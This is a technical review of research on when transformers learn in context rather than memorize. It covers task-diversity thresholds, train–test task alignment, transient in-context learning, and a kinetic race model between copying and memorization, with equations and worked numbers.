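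Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, combining the 12 caps with task counts from 4 to 2,048, to see how the two kinds of diversity interact. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks succeeded only inside the cap if it was narrow, but everywhere if it was wide. Wide caps also required more tasks before the networks did well inside them, presumably because the same number of vectors lies further apart on a larger surface. The exact boundaries between these outcomes depend on the cutoff chosen for low error.

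How widely the inputs are spread may also matter. When Goddard and colleagues drew the tasks from the whole sphere but the inputs $x$ from a cap, they saw a similar but much noisier change at about 105°.

### When training and test tasks vary in different directions

A cap excludes every task outside it, but a training set can also favour some tasks without excluding any. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied regression tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, a pattern described by a covariance matrix. They generated the training tasks with one matrix, $C_{\text{train}}$, and the test tasks with another, $C_{\text{test}}$.

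Their model is a simplified attention layer whose error has an exact formula when the problem is large. One part of the error depends on how well the test tasks line up with the training tasks:

$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}).$$

Here $d$ is the number of coefficients, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ gives the most weight to directions in which the training tasks vary least. It also depends on the number of training tasks, the context length and the noise, which limit how much the model can learn about $C_{\text{train}}$.

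A cruder measure replaces $\mathcal{K}$ with the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ and is easy to compute by hand. Suppose there are two coefficients, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4 in training.

| Test variances | Calculation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4 (same as training) | (1.6/1.6 + 0.4/0.4) / 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 and 1.6 (swapped) | (0.4/1.6 + 1.6/0.4) / 2 | 2.13 |
| 2 and 0 (all in the strong direction) | (2/1.6 + 0/0.4) / 2 | 0.63 |

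The last test set is easier than one that matches the training distribution. The full formula gives the same result. If the total variance is fixed and there is enough training data, the error is lowest when all the test tasks lie along the direction in which the training tasks vary most.

More training tasks therefore reduce the error when the test tasks follow the training distribution, but can increase it when the test tasks lie along directions that are weak in training. A rough calculation suggests that the increase comes from noise. With more tasks, the model learns to respond to more directions, and its estimate in each one is somewhat noisy because the context is short. If the test task lies in a weak direction, this extra noise can outweigh the small improvement there.

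Letey and colleagues also tested the measure on an ordinary two-layer transformer with 20 coefficients. They kept the training distribution fixed and varied the test distribution. The rank correlation between the measure and the errors was 0.99, where 1 means the predicted order matches perfectly. The cruder measure reached 0.96, so the corrections for limited data added little in this test.

The theory also implies that training on the test distribution isn't always best. If both distributions concentrate on some directions, but the training distribution does so more strongly, test error can be lower than if the two matched. This happens when there are few training tasks, because the model learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. The advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration hurts performance. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the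 Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe a different trade-off for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme tasks are more common. Heavy tails help a model pick out the right task when the test distribution has shifted, but they make generalization worse, especially when data is scarce.

### Combining directions from different tasks

A direction in which the training tasks don't vary at all is an extreme case of misalignment. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon and colleagues trained networks on groups of tasks that each use only some directions. For example, with 20 coefficients, one group might use only the first five and another only the next five, so no training task uses both sets together.

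For a simplified attention layer, they prove that the trained model still solves tasks that combine the two sets, provided the context is long enough. The combined tasks lie in the span of the training tasks, meaning that one can build them by adding multiples of training vectors. Outside the span, the model fails by a predictable amount. If the test tasks tilt out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the expected squared error becomes

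$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of directions in the span and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With $q = 10$, a tilt of 30° adds 2.5 to the error, a quarter of what the model would get by always answering zero. GPT-2-style transformers showed the same pattern, both on linear tasks and on functions built from cosine waves or polynomials. Goddard and colleagues also cite a study by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on regression vectors at right angles to all those in training.

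Kwon and colleagues suggest that networks generalize beyond the training distribution because the test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks, which can't be the whole explanation. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that span all ten dimensions, so by this criterion a network trained on it should solve every task on the sphere, but the networks of Goddard and colleagues did not. Being in the span therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, at least for an ordinary transformer, which can learn a procedure specialized to the cap.

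### Why a mixture can be easier to learn

Diversity also affects how quickly a network learns. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, counted families of functions, such as linear regression or parity, instead of single tasks. They trained transformers on one to six families at once and measured how many steps the loss took to leave its initial plateau. The figures below for each family are averages over all the mixtures that include it.

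| Families trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two secret bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

Each batch had the same total size, split evenly among the families. With six families, the network left the linear regression plateau about 19 times sooner, even though only a sixth of its sequences were linear regression.

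During the plateau, the network already recognizes which family a sequence comes from, but it gives the best answer for that family as a whole instead of using the examples to work out the particular function. Kim and colleagues propose that the hard part to learn is some structure the families share, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier to learn. In support of this, a network that had just left the plateau on one family learned another family faster.

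The researchers could not identify the shared structure. Training on a retrieval task that requires an induction head did not shorten the later plateaus much, so the structure is not simply an induction head. Mixing families doesn't always help. Adding other families did not speed up learning on sequences from random automata (simple rule-based machines), although adding those sequences sped up learning on the other families.

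The subspace theory, in which a model learns what its tasks have in common first, gives one way in which such a speedup can arise. Directions that two groups of tasks share vary in both groups, so the model receives a stronger signal about them. Learning them increases a weight that all directions depend on, which speeds up the rest. If $s$ is the fraction of all directions that the groups share, the ratio of the main part of the learning time to that for a single group covering all the directions is approximately

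$$\frac{1 + s}{1 + \sqrt{s}}.$$

The ratio is 1 when the groups share nothing or everything. It is lowest at $s \approx 0.17$, where diversity cuts the time by about 17%. This is far less than a 19-fold speedup, so the theory reproduces the direction of the effect but not its size.

Faster learning is also not evidence of a general algorithm. The parity family in the table has only 45 possible tasks, and Kim and colleagues trained on all of them, so a network could solve them by choosing among memorized functions.

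### Rare items and bursts

How often each item appears and how its appearances cluster also matter. The early evidence comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, in which Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label handwritten characters. The closest thing to a task here is one character with its label. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the network could either memorize them or copy them from the context. Each sequence had eight labelled images and a query. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images.

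The test of in-context learning used two unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels. Performance improved as the number of training characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, a number reached by rotating and flipping the images. Memory for the trained labels worsened as the number of characters grew. A large number of characters was not enough without bursts, which make the context useful for answering the query.

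Adding characters also makes each one appear less often, so the effect of the number of characters is hard to separate from the effect of their rarity. But even when each character had appeared the same number of times, the network trained on 1,600 characters memorized labels much more slowly than networks trained on fewer. Varying a character's labels or handwriting also favoured in-context learning.

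Chan and colleagues made the character frequencies uneven to get a network that both memorizes and uses the context. They made the frequency of the $r$-th most common character proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the network memorized the ten most common characters and still used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly this pattern, though the best value of $\alpha$ may differ in other settings. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes this and later work as showing that, without rare items, bursts and variation within classes, in-context learning emerges much later or not at all.

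### Why tasks are hard to count in text

In all these experiments, the researchers define the tasks before training. Kim and colleagues describe training on ordinary text as learning a very diverse mixture of tasks, but nothing in the text marks where one task ends and another begins. A French recipe followed by its English translation could be an example of translation, of translation from French, or of translating recipes, and each choice gives a different task count for the same corpus.

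Whether a task counts as seen or new is also a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues point out that words keep some of their meaning from one text to the next, but the context can change it. A few words and patterns are very common and most are rare, so any count depends heavily on how many of the rare ones it includes.

Coverage is also hard to measure. The angle between two regression vectors shows how similar the tasks are, but Goddard and colleagues note that there is no obvious equivalent for more general tasks. So it is unclear how to tell whether a text corpus is above or below a threshold such as $2^{14}$ regression vectors or a 120° cap, or whether a language model that solves an unfamiliar problem is generalizing within its training distribution or beyond it.

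## What lies between memorizing and a fully general algorithm?

Near the task-count threshold, many networks match neither the ideal memorizing predictor nor the ideal general one. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal found this for regression networks trained on $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ tasks. Such a network might blend the two solutions or use a third procedure. Each training run might also settle on one solution by chance, so that only the average over runs looks intermediate. Which of these happens seems to differ between experiments, and it can change during training, because some networks learn the general solution and later lose it.

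### Tasks halfway between two seen ones

Raventós and colleagues tested their regression networks on tasks that lie on a path between two training tasks $w^{(i)}$ and $w^{(j)}$:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{\|w^{(i)}\| + \|w^{(j)}\|}{2} \cdot \frac{\alpha w^{(i)} + (1-\alpha) w^{(j)}}{\|\alpha w^{(i)} + (1-\alpha) w^{(j)}\|}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The first factor gives every task on the path the average length of the two endpoints. Without it, the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length would be about 30% shorter than either, and shorter vectors produce smaller outputs, which are easier to predict.

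The midpoint is hard for a network that can only recall its training tasks. Two typical vectors in eight dimensions have length 2.8 and are roughly at right angles, so the midpoint is about 45° from each. Answering with either endpoint would add about 4.7 to the expected squared error, nearly 19 times the noise variance.

With $2^5$ training tasks, the network performed like the memorizing predictor along the whole path. With $2^{10}$, it beat that predictor at the midpoint but did worse than ridge regression. With $2^{15}$, just above the threshold, it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint, where the memorizing predictor failed.

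The intermediate result at $2^{10}$ tasks averages one network's performance over many pairs of tasks, not over separate runs that settled on different solutions. The network could be moderately good on every path, or very good on some and poor on others.

### A memorizer with blurred memory

A network with limited precision might store all its tasks, but only roughly. To test this, Raventós and colleagues built a blurred version of the memorizing predictor. It replaces each stored vector with a normal distribution centred on that vector, with variance $\epsilon^2$ in every direction. For each stored vector $w^{(k)}$, it makes the estimate

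$$\hat w_k = \left(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2} I\right)^{-1}\left(X^\top y + \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\, w^{(k)}\right),$$

and then averages these estimates, giving more weight to those whose distributions explain the examples better. Each estimate is a ridge regression that pulls towards a stored vector instead of towards zero.

Blurring can help a great deal on new tasks. In the earlier case with stored slopes of −1 and 2, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 2.00 from ten examples with an average output of 0.7. With $\epsilon^2 = 1$, the blurred version estimates 0.71. Too much blur hurts, though, because it makes the prior much wider than the true distribution of tasks.

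Raventós and colleagues chose the amount of blur that gave the lowest error on new tasks. This favours the blurred memorizer, since the network never trains on new tasks. The network still had a lower error on them than the blurred memorizer from $2^{13}$ training tasks upwards, which is slightly below the network's threshold of $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$. Uniform blurring therefore cannot explain how well the network does on new tasks, even before the switch.

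Blurred memory remains a possible explanation at smaller task counts, including the $2^{10}$ of the path test. The comparison also assumes that a network blurs every task equally, but it could store some tasks precisely and others not at all.

### Storing only some of the tasks

Gibson and colleagues looked for this kind of partial storage in their Markov-chain networks by scoring each training chain separately. The score for chain $k$ is

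$$\Delta_k = \big\langle L_{\text{network}} - L_{\text{counting}} \big\rangle_{k},$$

where $L$ is the average prediction loss per symbol and the brackets denote an average over sequences from that chain. Because the counting rule uses only the context, a clearly negative score suggests that the network knows something about that particular chain. If the loss is 2.05 for the counting rule and 2.00 for the network, for example, the score is −0.05.

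A network could also beat the counting rule on a few chains by chance. To see how often this happens, Gibson and colleagues trained three networks on an unlimited supply of chains and scored them on 10,000 fixed ones. The scores had a mean and standard deviation of about 0.001. The researchers therefore counted a chain as memorized only if its score was below −0.001, which should rarely happen in a network that has memorized no chains.

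The fraction of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training. Gibson and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and used the level where it flattened as the final fraction. Beyond about $2^8$ chains, this fraction fell roughly linearly as the number of chains grew. Using a cutoff of zero changed the slope of the decline but not the overall pattern.

In this experiment, a network can be intermediate because it has memorized only some of the chains. On the others, it might count as accurately as the ideal rule or somewhat less accurately, and the score doesn't show which. The regression tests average over tasks, so they cannot distinguish a network that has memorized some tasks from one that has memorized all of them imprecisely.

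### When chance decides

Chance matters most at the lower edge of the middle range. Gibson and colleagues trained 16 networks with different random seeds at each of several task counts and recorded how strongly each network's second layer ever behaved like an induction head. Nearly all the networks formed either a clear induction head or none. When they trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, some formed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps.

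The number of chains at which the change happened also varied between seeds. Gibson and colleagues therefore lined up the curves before averaging them, because a plain average would have made the change look more gradual than it was in any single run. Kirsch and colleagues' image classifiers similarly split into two groups. One proposed explanation is that the circuits compete during training.

This split concerns whether the general solution appears at all. A network that forms an induction head can still memorize some of its chains later.

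### General solutions that fade

Transient generalization happens in a middle range of task counts, as in the intermediate regression networks of Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues put this range at about 94 to about 7,000 chains. They extrapolated the upper end from how long the general solution lasts, which grew roughly as $1/(7{,}000 - K)^2$ with the number of chains $K$. They measured this time from the sudden drop in loss when the induction head forms until the training loss falls below that of the counting rule, which the network can achieve only by memorizing.

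Fading also occurs when the general solution already answers every training question correctly. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same handwritten characters as Chan and colleagues. Every training sequence was "bursty", with the query's character among the labelled images, so the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. The closest thing to a task is again one character with its label.

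Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In their standard setup, a 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 characters, in-context learning peaked and then disappeared. Recall from the weights slowly improved while the training loss kept falling, so the loss did not show that in-context learning was disappearing.

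They then varied the data and the network:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images per character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Character frequency proportional to 1/rank | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Character frequency proportional to 1/rank² | Never appeared |
| Wider internal vectors | Higher peak, slower decline |
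| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | No decline during the runs |

The number of characters mattered more than the amount of data. With the total fixed at 256,000 image–label pairs, 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. But using more characters only delayed the fading. The fading also occurred, and sooner, when clusters of word vectors from the LLaMA language models replaced the images.

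Only the penalty on large weights seemed to stop in-context learning from fading, at least within the length of the runs. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again, although the network didn't memorize the labels either. Whether fading occurs is a separate question from whether this penalty or the complexity of each solution explains it.

### A hybrid solution with shared parts

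When in-context learning fades, the network doesn't always end up purely memorizing. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers without feedforward layers on 12,800 characters. Each sequence had a query and two labelled images, one of which showed the query's character.

At the end of training, the network answered correctly when the right label was in the context, even if it was attached to the wrong image. When the right label was missing, the network did barely better than chance. It had therefore memorized which label belongs to each character, but could only use this knowledge to choose among the labels in the context. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. It is a clear case of a third procedure, distinct from both learning from the context and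 answering from the weights alone.

Swapping the two labels in the context showed which method the network preferred at each point. A network that follows the context then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the network gradually came to rely more on memory.

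The two methods share most of the second layer, whose attention heads find a label in the context and copy it to the output. At first, these heads form an induction head with the first layer. The first layer copies each image to the label that follows it, and the second layer finds the label whose image resembles the query. Later, the first layer's heads attend to their own position instead, and the second layer selects the label that the network has memorized for the query.

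Singh and colleagues found that replacing the second layer with its final version hardly changed the network's behaviour at any point after the initial plateau. When they instead froze the first layer partway through training, the balance between the two methods stopped changing. Both results suggest that the switch happens in the first layer.

### How the later solution helps the earlier one

The shared layer also helps explain why the network learns a solution that another eventually replaces. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with randomly assigned labels, which it could predict only from the context. It hit a plateau and learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on fixed labels.

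That second layer might have been left over from an earlier period of in-context learning. To rule this out, they trained another network on sequences that contained the correct label but no matching image, so copying from a matching image was never useful. Its second layer still enabled in-context learning if they took it after about 10 to 32 million sequences, but not earlier or later.

The later solution therefore helps the earlier one form, then replaces it. These experiments do not show that the earlier solution helps the later one. Once the hybrid solution had fully formed, switching to ordinary training data no longer produced in-context learning.

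A small mathematical model reproduces this sequence. It has four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with target values marked by stars. The general solution needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the hybrid needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The loss is

$$\begin{aligned} L = {}&\big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big) \\ &\times \|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2, \end{aligned}$$

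where $\otimes$ forms all products of the vectors' entries. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$, as the first layer cannot fully serve both solutions. In the simulation, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, so $a$ is faster to learn. With $\mu > 0$, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero, so $a$ first grows and then shrinks back as $d$ catches up. With $\mu = 0$, both solutions can reach zero loss, and the faster one stays.

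This suggested a way to keep in-context learning from fading. Two different drawings of the same character match imperfectly, which may leave the general solution with a slightly higher loss. Singh and colleagues therefore put the exact query image in the context, and in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer network, though even without the exact match, in-context learning faded so slowly there that it never fully disappeared during training.

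The two pair-based Markov-chain circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced also share a layer, but here the first layer keeps its role and the second changes. The shared layer could plausibly help in a similar way, but confirming this would require an experiment that transfers layers, like the one with characters.

### Thresholds and the length of training

Because general solutions can fade, a measured threshold depends on when training stops, unless the measurement allows for this.

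| Experiment | What the threshold marks | Threshold | With longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, eight-layer network | More data brings the network closer to ridge regression | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks | Same after 1 million steps instead of 500,000 |
| Regression, four-layer network | As above | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks | Same after 2 million steps instead of 500,000 |
| Markov chains, after 839 steps | Low error on new chains | 64 chains | Rises, as most networks with 32 to 1,024 chains return to memorizing |
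| Markov chains, at any time in training | An induction head forms | About 94 chains | Later fading cannot raise it |
| Markov chains, extrapolated | The network never memorizes | About 5,000 to 7,000 chains | Not tested directly |
| Modular rules | At least 75% accuracy on new tasks | 256 of 841 tasks | With exactly 256 tasks, much of the ability fades |

The evidence that a threshold persists under longer training is strongest for the two regression thresholds, but those runs were extended at most fourfold. In the character experiments, in-context learning that looked stable after 500,000 steps disappeared in runs up to a hundred times as long. A much longer regression run at a constant learning rate would be a stronger test.

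## Does limited memory force the switch, or does the general solution win a race?

The two main explanations for why networks stop memorizing when they have more training tasks are limited capacity and learning speed. According to the first, a network of fixed size can store only so many tasks, and beyond that number a general algorithm gives a lower training loss than memorizing only some of the tasks. According to the second, the network has enough capacity, but storing more tasks takes longer, while the time to learn the general algorithm stays about the same. With enough tasks, the general algorithm forms first and leaves so little error that memorizing almost stops.

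If limited memory forces the switch, the number of training tasks at which it happens should depend on the network's size and hardly at all on how fast its parts learn. If the general solution wins a race against memorization, speeding up or slowing down either one should change that number even when the network's size stays the same.

Evidence about network size alone doesn't settle the question. When Raventós et al. made their small regression transformer wider or deeper, its threshold rose, which suggests that limited memory forces the switch. Widening their larger transformer had no effect, and they suggest that it was already too large for capacity to matter. He et al. likewise attribute the strong memorizing of their six-layer network to excess capacity. But a larger network may also memorize faster, which would raise the threshold if the two solutions were in a race. *Why Diffusion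 Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that image generators with more weights started to memorize their training images earlier.

### A task that allows both solutions

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested the two explanations on a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each task pairs an item, which is a random vector of 63 numbers, with a label chosen at random from +1 and −1. They fixed $K$ such pairs before training. Each training sequence contains $N = 100$ of them, followed by a query, which always repeats one of the 100 items without its label. The network can therefore either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

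The copying test used new pairs, while the memory test used items from training but left the query's pair out of the context. Memorizing here means pure in-weights learning, where the network answers from what its weights store rather than from the context.

The network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. With far fewer than about 10,000 pairs, it memorized the labels and never learned to copy. With far more, it learned to copy and did not memorize, and the change between these two outcomes was sharp.

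At this threshold, the network had enough room to memorize. By a rough count, the MLP has at least 290,000 weights, while 10,000 labels amount to only 10,000 bits. Nguyen and Reddy also trained the MLP without the attention layer and found it could memorize 10,000 pairs almost perfectly.

### How memorizing slows copying

To explain the result, they built a minimal model with two separate parts whose outputs add up. The memorizing part is an MLP that sees only the query $x$ and produces a score $z_{\text{mem}}$. The copying part is a simplified attention layer with the score

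$$z_{\text{copy}} = w \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot x}}\; \ell_j,$$

where $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the items and labels in the context. The model gives the label +1 the probability $\sigma(z_{\text{mem}} + z_{\text{copy}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

Training changes two numbers in the copying part. $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours the item that matches the query, and $w$ sets how much the labels it reads affect the prediction. The items all have a length of about 1 and lie nearly at right angles to each other, so the share of attention that goes to the match is about

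$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + N - 1}.$$

With 100 pairs in the context, this share is 1% at $\beta = 0$, 60% at $\beta = 5$ and 97% at $\beta = 8$.

Both numbers start near zero and at first grow at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^\beta - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^\beta.$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is another quantity between 0 and 1 that depends only on the memorizing part. $c_1$ starts at ½, when the memorizing part is guessing, and falls towards zero as the memory improves.

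Because $c_1$ multiplies both rates, memorizing slows copying. Once the memorizing part gives the wrong label a probability of only 5%, copying develops at a tenth of the speed it would have without memorizing. The two parts share no weights and compete only through the loss. Training changes weights to reduce error, and the better the memory gets, the less error is left for copying to remove.

At first this effect goes in only one direction, because the copying part changes the loss by an amount of order $1/N$, too little to affect how fast the other part memorizes. Once copying has formed, it removes most of the error and slows memorization by a factor of about $e^{w}$, or about 150 at $w = 5$.

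### The condition for generalizing

Whether copying forms depends on how much it can develop before the memory is complete. Nguyen and Reddy measure this by adding up $c_1$ over the training time $t$:

$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\, dt'.$$

Without any memorizing, $c_1$ would stay at ½ and $I_K(t)$ would simply equal $t$. With memorizing, it grows more and more slowly. Copying forms when $I_K(t)$ reaches

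$$t_{\text{copy}} \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\, N e^{-\beta_0},$$

where $\beta_0$ is the starting value of $\beta$. This is also the time that copying would take if there were nothing to memorize. The network therefore learns to copy if

$$t_{\text{copy}} < I_K(\infty),$$

and $I_K(\infty)$ serves as a measure of the time needed to memorize $K$ pairs.

This condition covers both explanations. If the network has too little memory, $c_1$ never reaches zero, $I_K$ grows without limit, and copying always forms eventually. If it has enough, $I_K(\infty)$ can be finite, and the outcome depends on whether the network learns to memorize or to copy faster. Uneven item frequencies can also make $I_K$ grow without limit, even in a large network, because the loss then comes mostly from rare items that the network has not memorized.

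To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs alone on 500 to 50,000 equally frequent pairs. $I_K(\infty)$ was finite throughout this range, so they conclude that the threshold near 10,000 came from a race. They also found that

$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{0.7},$$

which means that ten times as many pairs take about five times as long to memorize.

The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to the context length $N$, because each match makes up a smaller share of a longer context. At the threshold $K^*$ the two times are equal, so

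$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}.$$

Doubling the context should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7 times. Nguyen and Reddy trained the original transformer, not the minimal model, with contexts of different lengths and found that the threshold grew as the context length to the power 1.41. The agreement is impressive because the 0.7 came from separate experiments with MLPs that had no context. Limited memory alone would not explain the rise, since a longer context adds no labels to memorize.

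They also measured the copying time by itself, training about 100 networks at each context length and replacing all the pairs at every step so that memorizing was impossible. The median time to learn copying grew in proportion to the context length, and a two-layer transformer gave the same result. The induction heads of Gibson and colleagues show a similar but slightly weaker dependence on sequence length.

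Another test changed how easily training finds the copying solution. The query comes from the context, so it is more likely to have the label that is more common in the context. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the answer is +1 with 55% probability. This small advantage pushes $w$ above zero, and $\beta$ then grows until copying forms. Nguyen and Reddy removed the advantage by giving every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind. According to the theory, $w$ and $\beta$ can then also become negative and lead to a worse solution.

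The transformer learned to copy much less often on this data, and the threshold rose greatly. Copying still gave the right answer every time. The network also had as much memory as before, so a lack of memory cannot explain the higher threshold.

### Why runs split near the threshold

In the minimal model, random starting weights can decide the outcome near the threshold. The time to learn copying depends exponentially on $\beta_0$. A network that starts at $\beta_0 = -0.2$ needs about 1.5 times as long as one that starts at 0.2, and its threshold is about 1.8 times as high. For task counts between the two thresholds, the network that starts at 0.2 will copy and the other will memorize.

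The theory also explains why few runs learn to copy late. $I_K(t)$ rises quickly at first and then levels off as the memory nears completion, so a network usually reaches the required value during the early rise or never does. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold. At 9,666 pairs, copying usually formed either fairly early or not at all within about 450,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues saw the same kind of split in networks trained on 94 Markov chains. Abrupt learning of the general solution and a small difference in timing could have produced that split too, although the exact formulas apply only to copying labels.

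### Why copying can fade

Winning the race does not make copying permanent, because the network continues to memorize, though very slowly. In the minimal model, this is not enough to remove copying. Without a penalty on large weights, $w$ keeps growing, and copying stays. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} w^2$, it settles at the value where

$$w e^w = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}.$$

$c_3$ measures how much error the memorizing part would leave if it predicted alone. It starts at about 1 and shrinks as the memory improves. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the copying strength $w$ is about 5.2 when $c_3$ is 1, 1.7 when $c_3$ is 0.01, and 0.6 when $c_3$ is 0.001. By then copying removes too little error to offset the penalty, so it fades.

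Copying faded in the experiments when the penalty was heavier on the attention layer than on the MLP. Increasing the penalty on the attention layer made copying fade sooner. In some runs, copying never formed.

This seems to contradict the earlier experiments with handwritten characters, in which a moderate penalty on large weights prevented fading. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a penalty on the whole network is hard to interpret because it affects both parts, and could slow memorizing as well as weaken copying. The balance between these effects might differ between networks. They did not test this explanation on the character networks.

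Singh and colleagues instead attribute fading to imperfect matches between the query and its example. The two accounts are compatible, because Nguyen and Reddy's items match exactly and, without a penalty, their theory also predicts no fading.

### Are the two parts really separate?

The minimal model assumes that copying and memorizing happen in separate parts of the network. In a real transformer, the attention layer's output passes through the MLP, so copying and memorizing could easily interact. Nguyen and Reddy tested the assumption by checking a relation it implies between two losses.

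Suppose copying has formed and the query's pair is missing from the context. Attention then picks out some other item, whose label is wrong half the time. The stronger the copying, the more confident the mistakes. While copying dominates, the theory predicts

$$L_{\text{missing}} \approx -\tfrac12 \ln L_{\text{new}},$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on new pairs with a match in the context. If that loss is 0.01, the loss with the pair missing should be about 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 that a network gets by guessing. A mirror-image formula applies once memory has taken over. The transformer's losses followed both formulas closely as copying faded, so treating the two parts as separate works well for this network.

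The idea of a race fits the networks of Singh and colleagues less well. Both solutions in those networks use the same second layer, and partly learning the slower, memory-based solution can speed up the faster one, in-context learning, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model memorizing only slows copying.

Timing still matters when the solutions share parts, because a fully formed memory-based solution prevents in-context learning from appearing. Singh and colleagues suggest this may explain why Chan and colleagues saw no in-context learning with some kinds of data, where the memory-based solution forms too quickly.

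### The first threshold for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues tested the race explanation more directly by changing how fast the network learned each solution. Their first threshold is about 94 chains, above which an induction head forms. Adding chains slows memorizing but hardly affects when the induction head forms.

They describe the competition with a simple mixture of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

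$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\, \hat\pi_a + (1 - \vartheta)\, \hat\pi_b.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the predicted distribution over the next symbol, and $\vartheta$ is the weight of circuit $a$ in the mixture. Training increases $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. Each circuit's corrections are also proportional to its weight. At $\vartheta = 0.9$, circuit $b$ has a weight of only 0.1, so it improves slowly and falls further behind. If $\vartheta$ adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide which one develops, even if the other would have predicted better in the end.

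In the first experiment, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head. They cut the learning rate of its first step, attending to the previous symbol, to a tenth and left the network's calculations unchanged. They also trained for ten times as many training steps to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled. The network's capacity stayed the same, so this is strong evidence for a race. The effect may have been only twofold because the slowdown applied to just one of the induction head's two steps.

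The second experiment sped up memorizing. Gibson and colleagues gave the last feedforward layer a learned vector that identified the current chain, so the network no longer had to infer it from the sequence. This raised the threshold about tenfold.

The second result is larger but harder to interpret. The extra vector also removes part of the work of memorizing, so the network might memorize more chains as well as memorize them faster. To check what each change did, Gibson and colleagues looked at networks far from the threshold. Supplying the chain's identity sped up memorizing when there were few chains and did not affect the general circuit when there were many. Slowing the induction head delayed the general circuit but not memorizing. These checks support their explanation, although the estimates of the threshold come from only four random seeds.

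A rough count also suggests that the network probably still has room to memorize the chains at the first threshold. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 94 chains have about 8,500, while the network has about 91,000 weights.

### The second threshold and the limits of memory

Gibson and colleagues' second threshold is the extrapolated limit near 7,000 chains, above which the general solution would never fade. Under their fitted curve, halving the distance to this limit, for example by going from 3,000 chains to 5,000, makes the general solution last about four times as long.

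Limited memory is a more plausible constraint here. Seven thousand chains have 630,000 free probabilities, about seven times the number of weights in the network. This comparison is crude, because a network can store probabilities approximately and memorize only some of the chains.

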